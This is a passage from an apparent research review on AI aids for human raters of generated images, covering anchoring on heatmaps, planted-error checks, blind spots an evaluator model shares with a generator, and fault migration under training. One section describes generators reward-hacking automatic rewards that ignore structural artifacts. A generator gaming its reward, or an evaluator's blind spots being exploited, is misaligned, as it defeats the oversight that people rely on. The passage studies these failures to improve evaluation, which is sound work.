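| 30 | 27 | 35 | 62 |

When the heatmap flags half of the faults, raters find the same total number of faults as they would without it, but they find more of the flagged faults and fewer of the others. An experiment that reported only the total would show no effect.

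The aid's effect also depends on the kind of fault. Xiao and colleagues' segmenter found 54.2% of the area of faulty lettering, 23.5% of the area of structural faults and 0.3% of the area of physics errors. If those figures were roughly the shares of faults flagged, the same raters would find 72% of lettering faults, 59% of structural faults and 50% of physics errors, compared with 70% of each without the heatmap. The aid would help slightly with lettering but would make raters overlook more of the faults that localizers already miss.

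Radiology is a reasonable guide here. In many of these experiments, untrained people looked for something that was easy to recognise once they looked straight at it, as a sixth finger is. But they searched for one kind of target in hundreds of similar grey images, while raters look for many kinds of fault in varied pictures and usually have to score them too. In Zouhar and colleagues' translation experiment, raters who saw error marks found more of the errors that the marks had missed. This may differ from the radiology results because people can read a short text from start to finish even when some words are marked, while a picture has no such order. Marks therefore probably make image raters miss more of the unmarked faults, but the size of the effect is unknown.

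### Judging first and seeing the aid second

One remedy is to show the aid only after the rater has made a first judgement. Kunar (2022), in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, tested two versions of this, each with 20 untrained people. Each person searched 1,000 mammograms per condition, 100 of which contained a cancer. A red box marked the cancer in 60 of those, marked the wrong place in 20 and was absent from the other 20. Boxes also appeared on 225 healthy images, so only about one box in five marked a cancer.

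In the first experiment, people could ask to see the marks after giving an answer, but did so on only 34% of images. They missed more cancers than when the marks appeared from the start (32% against 26%) but raised fewer false alarms (17% against 30%). In the second experiment, the marks always appeared after the first answer, which people could then change. They missed fewer cancers than when the marks appeared from the start, especially when a mark was in the wrong place, and raised no more false alarms.

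This is the best evidence for any of the remedies, but some of the benefit may come from a second look at the image rather than from judging first. The same people took part in both conditions, but they saw each image twice when they judged before the marks appeared and only once when the marks were there from the start. A third condition, with two looks and the marks visible both times, would help to separate these effects.

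People may also search less carefully the first time because they know help is coming. Kunar cites eye-tracking work by Du-Crow and colleagues in which people covered less of the image on a first look before CAD than when they had no CAD. A developer could discourage this by using the first judgement as a rating in its own right and randomly withholding the aid on some images.

For image rating, the rater would score the mug image and mark any faults, then see the machine answers or heatmap and revise. Storing both versions would show which changes followed the aid. The second step should be automatic, because raters who can skip it probably often will. It adds time to every image, so a developer might use it only when the first judgement and the aid disagree, but raters would then get no second look at images where they and the aid have made the same mistake.

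### Warnings, graded marks, pay and planted errors

Telling people that the aid makes mistakes can help if the warning is strong enough. In *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, describing the aid's drawbacks had no effect in one experiment, but a stronger warning with clearer instructions reduced overreliance in the next. A warning may also lead people to change good answers. When Subramanya and colleagues told participants that their model had performed poorly in the past, participants adjusted its estimates more than before, although the estimates themselves had not changed. A warning to image raters should therefore name the kinds of error the aid makes, such as failing to highlight physics errors on the heatmap.

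Software can also grade its marks by confidence instead of drawing a box around anything above a threshold. In *Improving Human-Machine Cooperative Visual Search With Soft Highlighting*, Kneusel and Mozer (2017) made regions more or less prominent according to a classifier's confidence. They report that people did better with this soft highlighting than with hard-edged marks, on both synthetic and natural images. An artifact heatmap is already graded, so this result is a reason not to convert it to boxes. But hiding the faint parts of a heatmap to reduce false alarms removes some of the gradation, so developers need to test the cutoff and the grading together. Grading also depends on good calibration, since a heatmap that was confidently wrong as often as Desmond and colleagues' weaker aid would often be brightest in the wrong places.

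Showing raters which parts of an image they have already looked at may not help them, even though people remember this poorly. *Simple eye-movement feedback during visual search is not helpful* reports that such feedback did not help people search.

Financial incentives have had little effect so far. Beck, Eckman and colleagues offered half of their participants a £0.75 bonus, on top of a £1.95 fee, if they were among the most accurate 10%, but this made no meaningful difference. The bonus may have been too small or seemed out of reach, or people may already have been doing their best at a task they found hard. The experiment didn't test paying for each correction, which would be a poor idea because a rater could earn the most by rejecting everything. If two of ten answers were wrong, rejecting all ten would leave the rater with only two right. Paying for accuracy avoids this problem but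 is possible only on items with known answers.

The same experiment tested the effect of requiring corrections. Half of the participants had to enter the right figure whenever they rejected a suggestion, and this group rejected fewer suggestions, both right and wrong. Accuracy was 68% with the requirement and 66% without it, and a regression showed no difference, although Beck, Eckman and colleagues present this drop in rejections as a harm. In image rating, a yes/no correction takes one click, so the issue would mainly arise if raters had to draw a new region after deleting a patch from a heatmap. The researchers suggest having one group judge the suggestions and another supply the corrections, which would spare those judging the aid the extra work.

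Planting wrong machine answers among the real ones might both measure overreliance and reduce it. Beck, Eckman and colleagues propose placing manipulated items throughout a task but didn't test this. Indirect evidence that it could help comes from a laboratory search task described by Kunar, in which people missed 7% of targets that appeared on half of the trials, 16% of those on a tenth and 30% of those on one in a hundred. If wrong machine answers are similarly easy to miss when they are rare, planting more of them could keep raters looking for them. It could also make raters reject more right answers, so an experiment should measure both effects.

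Planting errors is a useful way to measure overreliance even if it doesn't change raters' behaviour. A rater who accepts 6 of 20 planted errors has an overreliance rate of 30%, but the 95% interval of about 12% to 54% is too wide to rank individual raters. Pooling the results of enough raters would give a usable figure for the aid. The planted errors should resemble the aid's real ones. For the mug image, a false "yes" to "Is the hand reaching for the left mug?" is a better test than a false "no" to "Is there a shelf?". The developer has to correct or remove the planted answers afterwards, or those that raters accepted will remain in the dataset as human judgements.

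## Errors that the evaluating model shares with the generator

An aid helps raters most when it catches errors that they overlook. It might miss more errors if it resembles the generator that made the images. The evidence for this is indirect, because none of the tests below directly compared how often an evaluator misses the natural errors of related and unrelated image generators. Most of the evidence also comes from models that judged images without human raters.

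### When people and the aid miss the same errors

Suppose a set of images contains 100 errors. People working alone miss 40 of them, and the aid working alone misses 20. If these misses are independent,

errors missed by both = 100 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 8

But all 20 of the aid's misses could also be among the 40 that people miss.

| Overlap between the misses | Missed by both | Caught by at least one |
|---|---|---|
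| None | 0 | 100 |
| What chance would produce | 8 | 92 |
| Complete | 20 | 80 |

Without the aid, people catch 60, so the aid helps even when the overlap is complete. These totals assume that raters accept every correct warning and search as carefully as they would without the aid. The experiments on anchoring give reason to doubt this.

People and the aid will probably miss some of the same errors, because tiny or half-hidden faults are hard for both to find. A developer can measure this overlap by having people and the aid separately judge images with known errors, then counting the errors that both missed.

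An aid that resembles the generator may miss more of that generator's errors than it misses on average. For example, it might miss 20% of errors across all generators but 35% of those from the one it resembles. Suppose a human rater misses 40 of 100 errors from that generator. If the aid's misses are independent of the rater's, 14 errors would go uncaught instead of 8. If the rater also misses every error the aid misses, 35 would go uncaught. Testing the aid on other generators' images would not reveal this weakness.

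### Shared blind spots and plain weakness

An evaluator shares a blind spot with a generator if it misses that generator's errors more often than comparable errors from another source. An evaluator that misses 35% of errors from every generator is weak, but it doesn't share a blind spot with any particular one.

It is hard to be sure that errors are comparable, because one generator's extra fingers may be smaller or better drawn than another's. Control evaluators that are unrelated to either generator can help to correct for this:

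sharing = [m(E, G) − m(E, H)] − [m(C, G) − m(C, H)]

Here m is the share of errors missed, E is the evaluator under test, G is the related generator, H is an unrelated generator, and C is the average of the control evaluators. The figures in this example are invented.

| | Misses on G's errors | Misses on H's errors | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator E | 35% | 20% | 15 points |
| Controls C | 30% | 25% | 5 points |

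The controls also miss more of G's errors, which suggests that those errors are somewhat harder to find. Subtracting the controls' 5-point difference leaves 10 points attributable to errors that the evaluating model shares with G.

The argument for expecting shared blind spots has three premises:

1. Generators and evaluators often contain the same pretrained encoder, a component that turns text or images into lists of numbers.
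2. They learn from similar collections of images and captions.
3. They pick up the same expectations from text, such as that dogs have four legs.

The argument's conclusion is that the evaluator and the generator fail in the same places, so the evaluator tends to miss the generator's errors. This doesn't necessarily follow even if all three premises are true, because drawing a picture and checking one are different tasks.

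### Common encoders

The argument about encoders comes from *Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024), a study of VLMs that rely on CLIP. CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, trained together so that an image and its caption get similar vectors. Most open VLMs at the time used CLIP's image encoder. If CLIP gives two visibly different images almost the same vector, a VLM that depends on it may have trouble telling them apart.

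The researchers searched two large image collections for such "CLIP-blind pairs". A pair qualified if the cosine similarity of its vectors was above 0.95 in CLIP but below 0.6 in DINOv2, an image encoder trained without captions. They wrote 300 simple questions about 150 pairs, such as whether a dog is facing left or right. People answered 95.7% of the questions correctly. VLMs got credit for a pair only if they answered both questions correctly. All except GPT-4V and Gemini scored below 25%, the level expected from guessing.

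The questions covered nine visual patterns, including counting and orientation. CLIP's accuracy on these patterns correlated above 0.7 with that of LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP, two VLMs that use CLIP. With only nine points, a correlation of 0.7 has a 95% interval of about 0.07 to 0.93, and some patterns may be hard for any model. Changing the encoder gives better evidence. Adding DINOv2 features to LLaVA improved its performance on these questions, although replacing too much of CLIP made it worse at following instructions.

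This is good evidence that a VLM can inherit weaknesses from its encoder, but the study didn't test whether VLMs miss generators' errors. Generators that contain CLIP normally use its text encoder to process the prompt, while VLMs use its image encoder to process the picture. If the text encoder fails to capture the word "left" in the mug prompt, the generator may draw the hand reaching for the wrong mug, but the image encoder may still represent the hand's position correctly.

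Basappa, Goel and colleagues (2026) compared the two sides in *AMVICC*. They gave the same 300 questions to 11 newer VLMs, turned the questions into prompts for three generators, and had people grade the images. The table shows average accuracy on individual questions and images.

| Visual pattern | VLMs | Generators |
|---|---|---|
| Counting | 75% | 64% |
| Position and relations | 75% | 70% |
| Orientation | 74% | 73% |
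| State or condition | 79% | 76% |
| Text | 82% | 64% |
| Presence of a feature | 90% | 76% |
| Structure | 83% | 87% |
| Viewpoint | 78% | 87% |
| Colour and appearance | 88% | 88% |

Basappa and colleagues conclude that VLMs and generators often fail in the same ways, especially in counting and position. But across the nine patterns, the correlation between the VLM and generator results is only about 0.42, which is compatible with no relationship given so few points.

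Text is the clearest exception. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image had the most trouble with counting and text, but Gemini 2.5 Pro, a VLM from the same company, did best on text, answering 93% of those questions correctly. It answered 79% of the counting questions correctly. The test has only 14 text questions, so the exact figures are unreliable.

Even a close match between the columns wouldn't show that the VLMs and the generators share a blind spot, because the VLMs answered questions about existing images. Basappa and colleagues didn't have the VLMs check the images that the generators had got wrong.

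### Common training data

If web images rarely show something, a generator may draw it badly and a VLM may fail to recognise it. But generators also fail at things that are in their training data. In *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders*, Bohacek, Fel and colleagues (2025) looked for these failures by comparing real images with images that four older generators made from the same captions.

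They used DINOv2 to encode each image and a second network to split the result into 32,000 visual concepts. For each concept, they calculated

δ = σ(average strength in generated images − average strength in real images)

where σ is the same function as in the reward model's loss, so equal averages give 0.5. They called a concept suppressed if δ was below 0.1, which requires the average to fall by about 2.2, and exaggerated if δ was above 0.9. The suppressed concepts included bird feeders, DVDs and the white space on documents, while palm trees and wooden backgrounds were exaggerated.

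An encoder separate from the generators could therefore detect things that appeared in real images but that the generators had left out. This is evidence against the idea that missing data explains every failure and must affect evaluators too. However, the method can find only concepts that DINOv2 represents, so it would miss anything that both DINOv2 and the generators handle badly. It also compares averages over many images, whereas a rater needs to know whether a particular image lacks its bird feeder.

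### Common expectations

VLMs often report what is normal instead of what an image shows. Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models are Biased*, altered familiar things, for example by adding a leg to an animal or a stripe to the Adidas logo, and asked five VLMs to count. All five were correct on the unaltered versions. On the altered images, their accuracy averaged 17%, and 76% of their answers matched the familiar version. Accuracy was about 1% for birds with three legs and 2.5% for mammals with five.

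Hiding the background raised average accuracy by 21 points. The surroundings probably helped the VLMs recognise the subject, which then suggested the familiar answer.

Suppose a generator and a VLM share a bias toward four-legged dogs. Whether this bias makes the VLM miss an error depends on the prompt.

| Prompt | What the image shows | The VLM counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| "a dog with five legs" | Four legs | Four | It catches the error |
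| "a dog with five legs" | Five legs | Four | It raises a false alarm |
| "a dog" | Five legs | Four | It misses the artifact |

In the first row, the shared expectation helps because the generator has drawn a normal dog instead of the unusual one requested, and the VLM correctly reports four legs. The VLM misses an error only in the last row, where the generator has departed from the expectation. A VLM that reports five fingers on a six-fingered hand makes the same kind of mistake. This weakness could make an aid much less reliable even if the generator doesn't share it.

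Vo and colleagues made the photorealistic images with tools from Google and OpenAI, and the VLMs they tested included models from both companies. To check whether this overlap mattered, they compared VLMs from different families and found the same failures. This suggests a general weakness, at least for faults that someone requested.

### How often evaluators missed errors in 2026 tests

In *Seeing Isn't Believing*, Khan, Suryanarayanan and colleagues (2026) added errors to generated images. Gemini-3-Pro-Image made an image for each prompt, Gemini-3.1-Pro wrote an instruction for adding an error, and Gemini-3-Pro-Image edited the image. People reviewed the results and removed from the main test any errors that were too obvious or shouldn't affect the score. The table shows how often each VLM missed an error, either by leaving its score unchanged or, in a comparison, by failing to choose the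 original.

| Evaluation method | Gemini-3.1-Pro | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-397B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One overall score | 46% | 54% | 53% | 55% |
| Separate scores, with a scoring guide | 32% | 34% | 38% | 48% |
| Comparison with the original on separate qualities | 18% | 24% | 24% | 26% |

Violations of physics and common sense were the hardest to detect. The VLM's explanation sometimes described an image error that didn't lower the score, so a rater might learn more from the explanation than from the score.

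Gemini-3.1-Pro missed the fewest errors in eight of the nine setups that Khan and colleagues tried, although the images came from the same company's generator. A strong blind spot shared by models from the same company should have put it at a disadvantage. But Gemini-3.1-Pro had proposed these errors, which may have made them easier for it to detect. It may also be better at evaluating images from any source, but the test used only one generator and so couldn't check this.

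Some of Gemini's advantage may also come from a greater tendency to change its score. When the edit was harmless, Gemini's overall score stayed the same 55% of the time, compared with 63 to 68% for the other models.

*SalArt-VQA* measures this readiness more directly. It has 3,681 multiple-choice questions about 950 images: 475 with a conspicuous artifact, 356 similar real photographs, and 119 generated images without the specific defect that the questions describe. Most of the artifacts arose without anyone requesting them, in images from Imagen 4, Midjourney and FLUX.2. For each image with an artifact, the VLM had to say whether one was present, name the affected part, and choose the right box around it and the right description.

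| Evaluator | Artifacts detected | Real photos not flagged | All four answers right on artifact images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.4% | 50.3% | 53.3% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 86.3% | 68.3% | 33.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 83.4% | 93.3% | 32.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47.6% | 100% | 11.8% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 33.3% | 96.6% | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 4.6% | 100% | 1.9% |
| People | 100% | 99.5% | 100% |

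Gemini 3.1 Pro missed only three of the 475 artifacts, so it missed at most three of those made by Google's own Imagen 4. But it also reported artifacts in half of the real photos, so its high detection rate partly reflects a tendency to answer "yes". On the 119 generated images without the specific defect, it never answered all three follow-up questions correctly, which would have required choosing "none of these" each time.

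GPT-5.4 missed 95% of the artifacts, but none of the three main generators came from its maker, OpenAI, so the misses are much more likely to reflect caution or weakness at the task than a blind spot shared by models from the same maker. VLMs were instructed not to answer "yes" just because an image looked generated, and some may have applied this too strictly. The overall results don't separate Imagen, Midjourney and FLUX. Breaking them down by generator would be an easy first test for shared errors, provided that enough errors came from each.

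*Evaluating the Evaluators* (Zhao, Wang et al., 2026) tested 23 VLMs on real photographs and images from 22 generators. Gemini-3-Pro answered 91.0% of questions about content correctly, and the best human expert answered 80.6%. On questions about visual quality, which include structural artifacts, Gemini-3-Pro got 60.3% right and the expert got 66.3%. Qwen3-VL-32B got 90.1% right on content and 75.3% on visual quality. A developer should therefore test a VLM separately on each task the aid will perform.

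Each question has two recorded answers, one based on what the image shows and one based on the prompt. The VLMs didn't receive the prompts, but their accuracy was about 10 points lower when the two answers differed. In those cases, on average across models, 88.6% of their wrong answers matched the answer based on the prompt.

That percentage is weaker evidence than it seems that VLMs complete an image in the way the generator should have drawn it, because about two-thirds of the questions have only two options. If the prompt asked for a shelf and the image shows none, the only wrong answer to "Is there a shelf?" is the intended one. If the wrong answers followed the same mix of question types, and the other questions had four options each, a VLM that picked wrong answers at random would match the intended content about 79% of the time.

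The remaining difference is too small to support a strong conclusion on its own. Zhao and colleagues also describe their result as an association and note that images with mismatches may just be harder. A VLM used as an aid usually receives the prompt or questions based on it, so it could be drawn more strongly to the intended answer, an effect their test doesn't measure.

### Models that can answer what they cannot draw

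If shared parts caused shared failures, those failures should overlap most in a single model that both answers questions and makes images. *Quantifying the Gap between Understanding and Generation within Unified Multimodal Models* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested such models on GapEval, a set of 646 questions that a model can answer in words or with a picture. In one counting question, the model sees three ducks and two birds and must swap the numbers, either by writing "two ducks and three birds" or by drawing them.

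Wang and colleagues report how often a model was right in text, in its image, and in both. Readers can calculate from these figures how often its text answer was right when its image was wrong.

| Type of question | Model | Drawn correctly | Text right when the drawing was wrong | Text right when the drawing was right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World knowledge | Bagel | 59% | 87% | 89% |
| World knowledge | GPT-Image-1 | 68% | 91% | 98% |
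| Counting | Bagel | 8% | 16% | 29% |
| Counting | GPT-Image-1 | 10% | 20% | 70% |
| Following instructions | Bagel | 76% | 53% | 61% |
| Following instructions | GPT-Image-1 | 90% | 100% | 95% |
| Reasoning | Bagel | 5% | 35% | 46% |
| Reasoning | GPT-Image-1 | 56% | 50% | 91% |

The best evidence that an evaluating model need not share the generator's errors comes from tests of world knowledge. When Bagel, an open model, failed to draw the answer, it still gave the right answer in text 87% of the time, almost as often as when it drew the answer correctly. A model can therefore identify what a picture should show even when it fails to draw it.

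The counting results are much less encouraging, since both models usually failed in text when they failed to draw the right numbers. GPT-Image-1's results also suggest some overlap in reasoning, where its text was right 91% of the time after a correct drawing and 50% after a wrong one. This overlap doesn't establish a shared blind spot, because a hard question is likely to cause errors in both drawings and text. If unrelated VLMs failed on the same questions, difficulty would be the better explanation.

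Wang and colleagues also changed what some models knew by training them only on text answers or only on images. This often had little effect on the other kind of output, which is further evidence that a model's ability to answer in text can be largely separate from its ability to generate images.

None of this shows that a model would detect the errors in its own images. Bagel might describe a landmark correctly but miss that its drawing has the wrong number of towers. Testing that would require showing the model its failed drawings and asking what is wrong with them.

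### An experiment that would isolate sharing

Such an experiment could test generators and VLMs from at least two companies that offer both. Each generator would receive the same prompts, none of which would ask for errors. People who didn't know which generator had made an image would inspect it slowly and record its faults. The researchers would then match the faults by kind, size and visibility, and have all the companies' VLMs and some unrelated control VLMs judge every one.

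Research on models that judge text offers ways to analyse the results. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) measures how much more a judge favours a related generator than people do, then subtracts the corresponding figure for six control judges. This is close to the sharing formula, but it measures preference instead of missed errors.

*CAREBench* (2026), which studies whether models give unsafe answers to children, fits a regression that could be adapted for images with confirmed errors:

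log-odds of catching an error = constant + b × same family + evaluator effect + generator effect

"Same family" is 1 when the same company made the evaluator and the generator, and 0 otherwise. The evaluator effect accounts for differences in how strict the VLMs are, and the generator effect accounts for differences in how hard each generator's errors are to find. A negative b would mean that evaluators catch fewer errors from generators in their own family than those two effects predict.

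The VLMs would also need to judge clean images from each generator, because otherwise a VLM that reports errors in every image would appear to have no blind spots. The sample would need to be large too. With the invented miss rates from earlier, 500 errors per generator and independent judgements, the 95% interval would extend about 8 points on either side of the 10-point effect.

Even a positive result wouldn't identify the cause. To test the encoder premise, researchers could train two VLMs that differ only in their image encoders, much as *Eyes Wide Shut?* did with LLaVA, and compare them on images from generators with and without CLIP.

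The experiment would also leave out any error that the human inspectors missed. Planted errors, despite their limits, could partly fill this gap.

### Whether an evaluator from another family helps

The evidence on family bias in other tasks is mixed. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) found that all the VLMs it tested as judges of text about images favoured their own output to some degree, and that related Qwen models showed signs of favouring one another. Claude and GPT judges in *Play Favorites* (2025) tended to score text from their own families higher. *CAREBench* found modest leniency towards a judge's own family.

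By contrast, *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) found no detectable preference among judges for their own model's text. It suggests that models may instead prefer model-written text in general. If image evaluators from different model families also share weaknesses, switching to another company's VLM won't remove them. The counting results from Basappa and colleagues and from Vo and colleagues suggest that such shared weaknesses exist.

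If two VLMs perform equally well, choosing the one from a different family than the generator is still an easy precaution, but it isn't worth accepting a much weaker VLM to do so. For example, suppose the related VLM misses 20% of errors on a test that excludes its own family's generator, and an unrelated one misses 30%. The related VLM is better unless shared errors raise its miss rate by more than 10 percentage points on that generator's images. Testing both on a few hundred checked images from the generator would settle the choice, whatever the cause of the difference.

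A developer could also use both VLMs. If their misses were independent, together they would miss only 6% of errors, but if the second missed every error the first did, they would miss 20% and the second would catch nothing new. The second VLM would also add false alarms. If each wrongly flagged 10% of the clean images, independently of the other, raters would see warnings on 19% of them.

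## What happens when generators are trained on aided ratings

A reward model trained on aided ratings learns from the faults raters noticed, and the aid influences which faults they notice. If an artifact heatmap usually marks bad hands but rarely marks faulty backgrounds, raters will probably lower scores more reliably for bad hands than for faulty backgrounds. The migration hypothesis is that a generator trained on such ratings will make fewer of the faults the aid flags, but will keep making the others or make more of them.

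A brief search of preprints in October 2026 found no experiment that trained a generator on aided ratings and then counted the faults the aid tends to miss. The nearest evidence comes from generators trained on automatic scores, heatmaps and critiques, without human raters in between.

### Removal, persistence and migration

Suppose 100 images from a generator contain 10 faults on hands and 10 in backgrounds. The aid flags 90% of the hand faults and 20% of the background faults, so it flags 11 in total. After training, the developer makes 100 new images from the same prompts. The table shows three possible results.

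| | Hand faults | Background faults | All faults | Flagged faults | Share in backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10 | 10 | 20 | 11 | 50% |
| Removal everywhere | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2.2 | 50% |
| Persistence in backgrounds | 2 | 10 | 12 | 3.8 | 83% |
| Migration to backgrounds | 2 | 15 | 17 | 4.8 | 88% |

With persistence, backgrounds' share of all faults rises to 83% even though backgrounds are no worse than before. Evidence of migration therefore requires a rise in the number of background faults, not just in their share. With migration, the flagged total falls by 56%, while the true total falls by only 15%. If background faults rose to 19, the images would have more faults in total than before training, but the aid would flag only 5.6 of them.

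The table assumes that the aid still flags the same share of each kind of fault after training. But the generator might learn to draw bad hands that the aid misses. If all 10 hand faults remained and the aid flagged only 20% of them, the flagged total would be 4, almost the same as with persistence. The developer would need people to inspect the images to tell these results apart.

Faults that don't affect the reward can persist because training does little to remove them. If they increase, one possible cause is that the same network draws both hands and backgrounds, so changes that improve hands can damage backgrounds. *Focus-N-Fix* (Xing, Saha and colleagues, 2025) similarly reports that tuning a generator to make its images less sexual can weaken its spatial positioning and counting. The generator might also learn to hide hands behind objects, which would give it more objects to get wrong.

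Human raters should reduce the imbalance. In an earlier invented example, raters with a heatmap found 90% of flagged faults and 50% of unflagged ones, compared with 70% of all faults without it. With the flag rates used here, aided raters would find

hand faults: 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 86%

background faults: 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 58%

The aid flags hand faults 4.5 times as often as background faults, but raters notice hand faults only about 1.5 times as often as background faults. Training directly on a heatmap should therefore favour hands more than training on aided ratings would. Still, raters would notice fewer background faults with the heatmap than without it.

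### Rewards that overlook structural faults

Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, studied what happens to faults that a reward doesn't measure. They trained two sizes of Janus-Pro, an open generator, with several automatic rewards. HPS predicts human preference, GDino uses an object detector to check for the requested objects, and ORM uses a fine-tuned VLM to judge whether the image matches the prompt. They also trained with HPS and GDino combined.

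Each reward mostly improved the qualities it was built to measure. Training on HPS produced vivid, over-saturated images, while training on GDino and ORM produced simpler scenes centred on the requested objects. With every reward, some images had structural artifacts, including distorted tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head.

To find out why the rewards allowed this, Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of images. Both images in a pair had the same prompt, but only one had artifacts. A reward got 1 point for a pair if it scored the clean image higher, 0.5 for a tie and 0 if it scored the faulty image higher.

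| Reward | Clean image higher | Tie | Faulty image higher | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MANIQA (image quality) | 80 | 0 | 122 | 0.39 |
| Aesthetic Score | 84 | 0 | 118 | 0.42 |
| DeQA (image quality) | 104 | 0 | 98 | 0.51 |
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 0.53 |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 | 0.56 |
| GDino | 46 | 143 | 13 | 0.58 |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 0.65 |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 0.68 |
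| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 | 0.80 |

Random choices would score about 0.5, so HPS was barely better than chance. MANIQA and Aesthetic Score gave the faulty image the higher score more often than the clean one. GDino and ORM usually gave both images the same score, and training on tied scores would not push a generator toward the clean image.

ArtifactReward is Hong and colleagues' own addition. It asks a VLM whether an image contains unrealistic artifacts and calculates

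score = P(no) / (P(yes) + P(no))

If "yes" has a probability of 0.3 and "no" has 0.6, the score is 0.67. Software improved the question's wording by examining the VLM's mistakes on about 200 labelled images, trying new versions and keeping the best. The final wording tells the VLM to ignore intentional surreal elements. Hong and colleagues don't say whether the labelled images were separate from the 202 test pairs, so the 80% accuracy may be too high.

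Next, they trained the generator again with ArtifactReward added to each setup. GPT-4o scored the resulting images for realism and aesthetics. The arrows show the change from the original setup to the one with ArtifactReward.

| Training reward | Small model: realism | Small model: aesthetics | Large model: realism | Large model: aesthetics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
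| HPS | 0.45 → 0.58 | 0.61 → 0.55 | 0.47 → 0.66 | 0.65 → 0.58 |
| GDino | 0.41 → 0.56 | 0.44 → 0.51 | 0.52 → 0.63 | 0.54 → 0.55 |
| ORM | 0.48 → 0.56 | 0.51 → 0.51 | 0.58 → 0.64 | 0.60 → 0.58 |
| HPS + GDino | 0.48 → 0.58 | 0.60 → 0.52 | 0.57 → 0.65 | 0.68 → 0.59 |

Adding ArtifactReward raised realism every time. It lowered aesthetics most when HPS was part of the reward, probably because the images became less saturated.

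These results fit persistence better than migration. On another automatic test, which measures how closely images match reality, training with the original rewards changed scores by less than 0.03. Adding ArtifactReward then raised them by 0.06 to 0.21. Structural faults therefore seem to have stayed at about their original level until a reward penalised them. The large model is a partial exception, because training with either HPS or GDino made its images less realistic. Over-saturated colour, rather than more structural faults, could explain the drop with HPS.

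Hong and colleagues tested automatic rewards rather than aided raters, and models also judged the final images. If those models and ArtifactReward missed the same kind of fault, the results wouldn't show it. The rewards scored whole images, so the experiment can't show whether faults moved from one part of an image to another.

### Training on scores and critiques

The projects below used more detailed feedback, and some used the locations of faults. None counted faults separately in flagged and unflagged areas, although two had people compare whole images.

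RAHF's developers used its plausibility scores to tune Muse. Muse made eight images for each of 12,564 prompts. The developers kept each prompt's best-scoring image if its score passed a fixed threshold, then trained Muse on the kept images. Six people compared images from the original and tuned versions on 100 new prompts, without knowing which was which. They found the tuned version's image more plausible in 52% of comparisons, about the same in 31% and less plausible in 17%.

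The raters saw the whole image without an aid, so a large increase in obvious background faults should have counted against the tuned version. Severe migration is therefore unlikely here, but small or moderate migration is still possible, because people would probably still prefer the tuned version if hands improved a lot and backgrounds got slightly worse. Persistence is also more likely than migration because Muse was learning from its own images. If background faults don't affect the score and aren't linked to hand faults, the selected images should have as many of them as the rejected ones.

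Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Diffusion Generative Models via Rich Preference Optimization*, turned written critiques into training examples. One VLM described how an image departed from its prompt, another turned the critique into editing instructions, and an image editor applied them. A reward model then scored the original and edited versions, and the higher-scoring one became the preferred image in the pair. About 60% of the edits scored higher than the originals on ImageReward.

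The editor left most of each image unchanged, so the two images in a pair differed mainly in what the critique had mentioned. This gives the generator a clearer training signal about what to change. But if both versions of the mug image have a six-fingered hand, the pair doesn't train the generator to draw five fingers. If the edit itself adds a sixth finger, the reward model has to detect it, and even ImageReward, the most accurate existing reward model on Hong and colleagues' pairs, often failed to penalise artifacts.

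Zhao and colleagues added 100,000 of these pairs to the training of a Stable Diffusion 1.5 model that had already learned from 100,000 human-labelled pairs. Its average ImageReward score rose from 0.28 to 0.44, compared with 0.36 for a model trained on 200,000 human-labelled pairs. They evaluated the images only with four reward models, including ImageReward, and no people checked for faults that the critiques had left out.

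### Training on heatmaps and boxes

Guo and colleagues used ImageDoctor's heatmaps to give different parts of an image different rewards. At each location, the method calculates

reward = score of the whole image + score of that location

It then compares the result with the same location in other images made from the same prompt. If the heatmap misses a warped shelf in the mug image, the shelf gets the same location score as a correctly drawn one. If the whole image scores well, training reinforces the warped shelf along with the rest of the image.

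When Guo and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium this way, its average ImageReward score rose from 0.82 to 1.03 with ImageDoctor's overall scores and to 1.10 with the heatmaps added. Two other automatic metrics also rose. Guo and colleagues show some images with fewer visible artifacts but report no human evaluation of the trained generator and no separate check of unflagged areas.

The heatmaps may also work differently in practice. *Where, What, Why, and Importance* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) says that ImageDoctor's public training code gives each image a single advantage, which is how far it scored above or below the others in its group. The code then multiplies this advantage by 1 − H at each location, where H is the heatmap's value. If H is 0.8 on the sixth finger and 0 on the shelf, the advantage is multiplied by 0.2 on the finger and by 1 on the shelf.

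| Image's advantage | Training signal on the finger | Training signal on the shelf |
|---|---|---|
| +1 (better than the group) | +0.2 | +1 |
| −1 (worse than the group) | −0.2 | −1 |

The finger gets less reinforcement than the shelf in a good image, as it should, but it also gets less correction in a bad image, even though it may be why the image scored badly. Zhang and colleagues were promoting a competing method, so their account is worth checking against the code.

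One method draws boxes around predicted faults and subtracts a penalty inside each box, penalizing more important faults more heavily. This should correct a flagged finger more sensibly, but a fault outside the boxes still gets the full image score.

*STAR* (2026) directs an image's reward towards the areas most closely linked to the words in the prompt. It finds these areas from the generator's internal connections between text and image, not from fault locations. A faulty background that the prompt doesn't mention may therefore have little effect on training, even if it lowers the overall score.

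### What DiffDoctor's users noticed

The most informative test of training on fault locations comes from Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *DiffDoctor*. They trained an artifact detector on more than a million images, then adjusted several generators to lower the detector's confidence that each pixel was faulty. In the best version,

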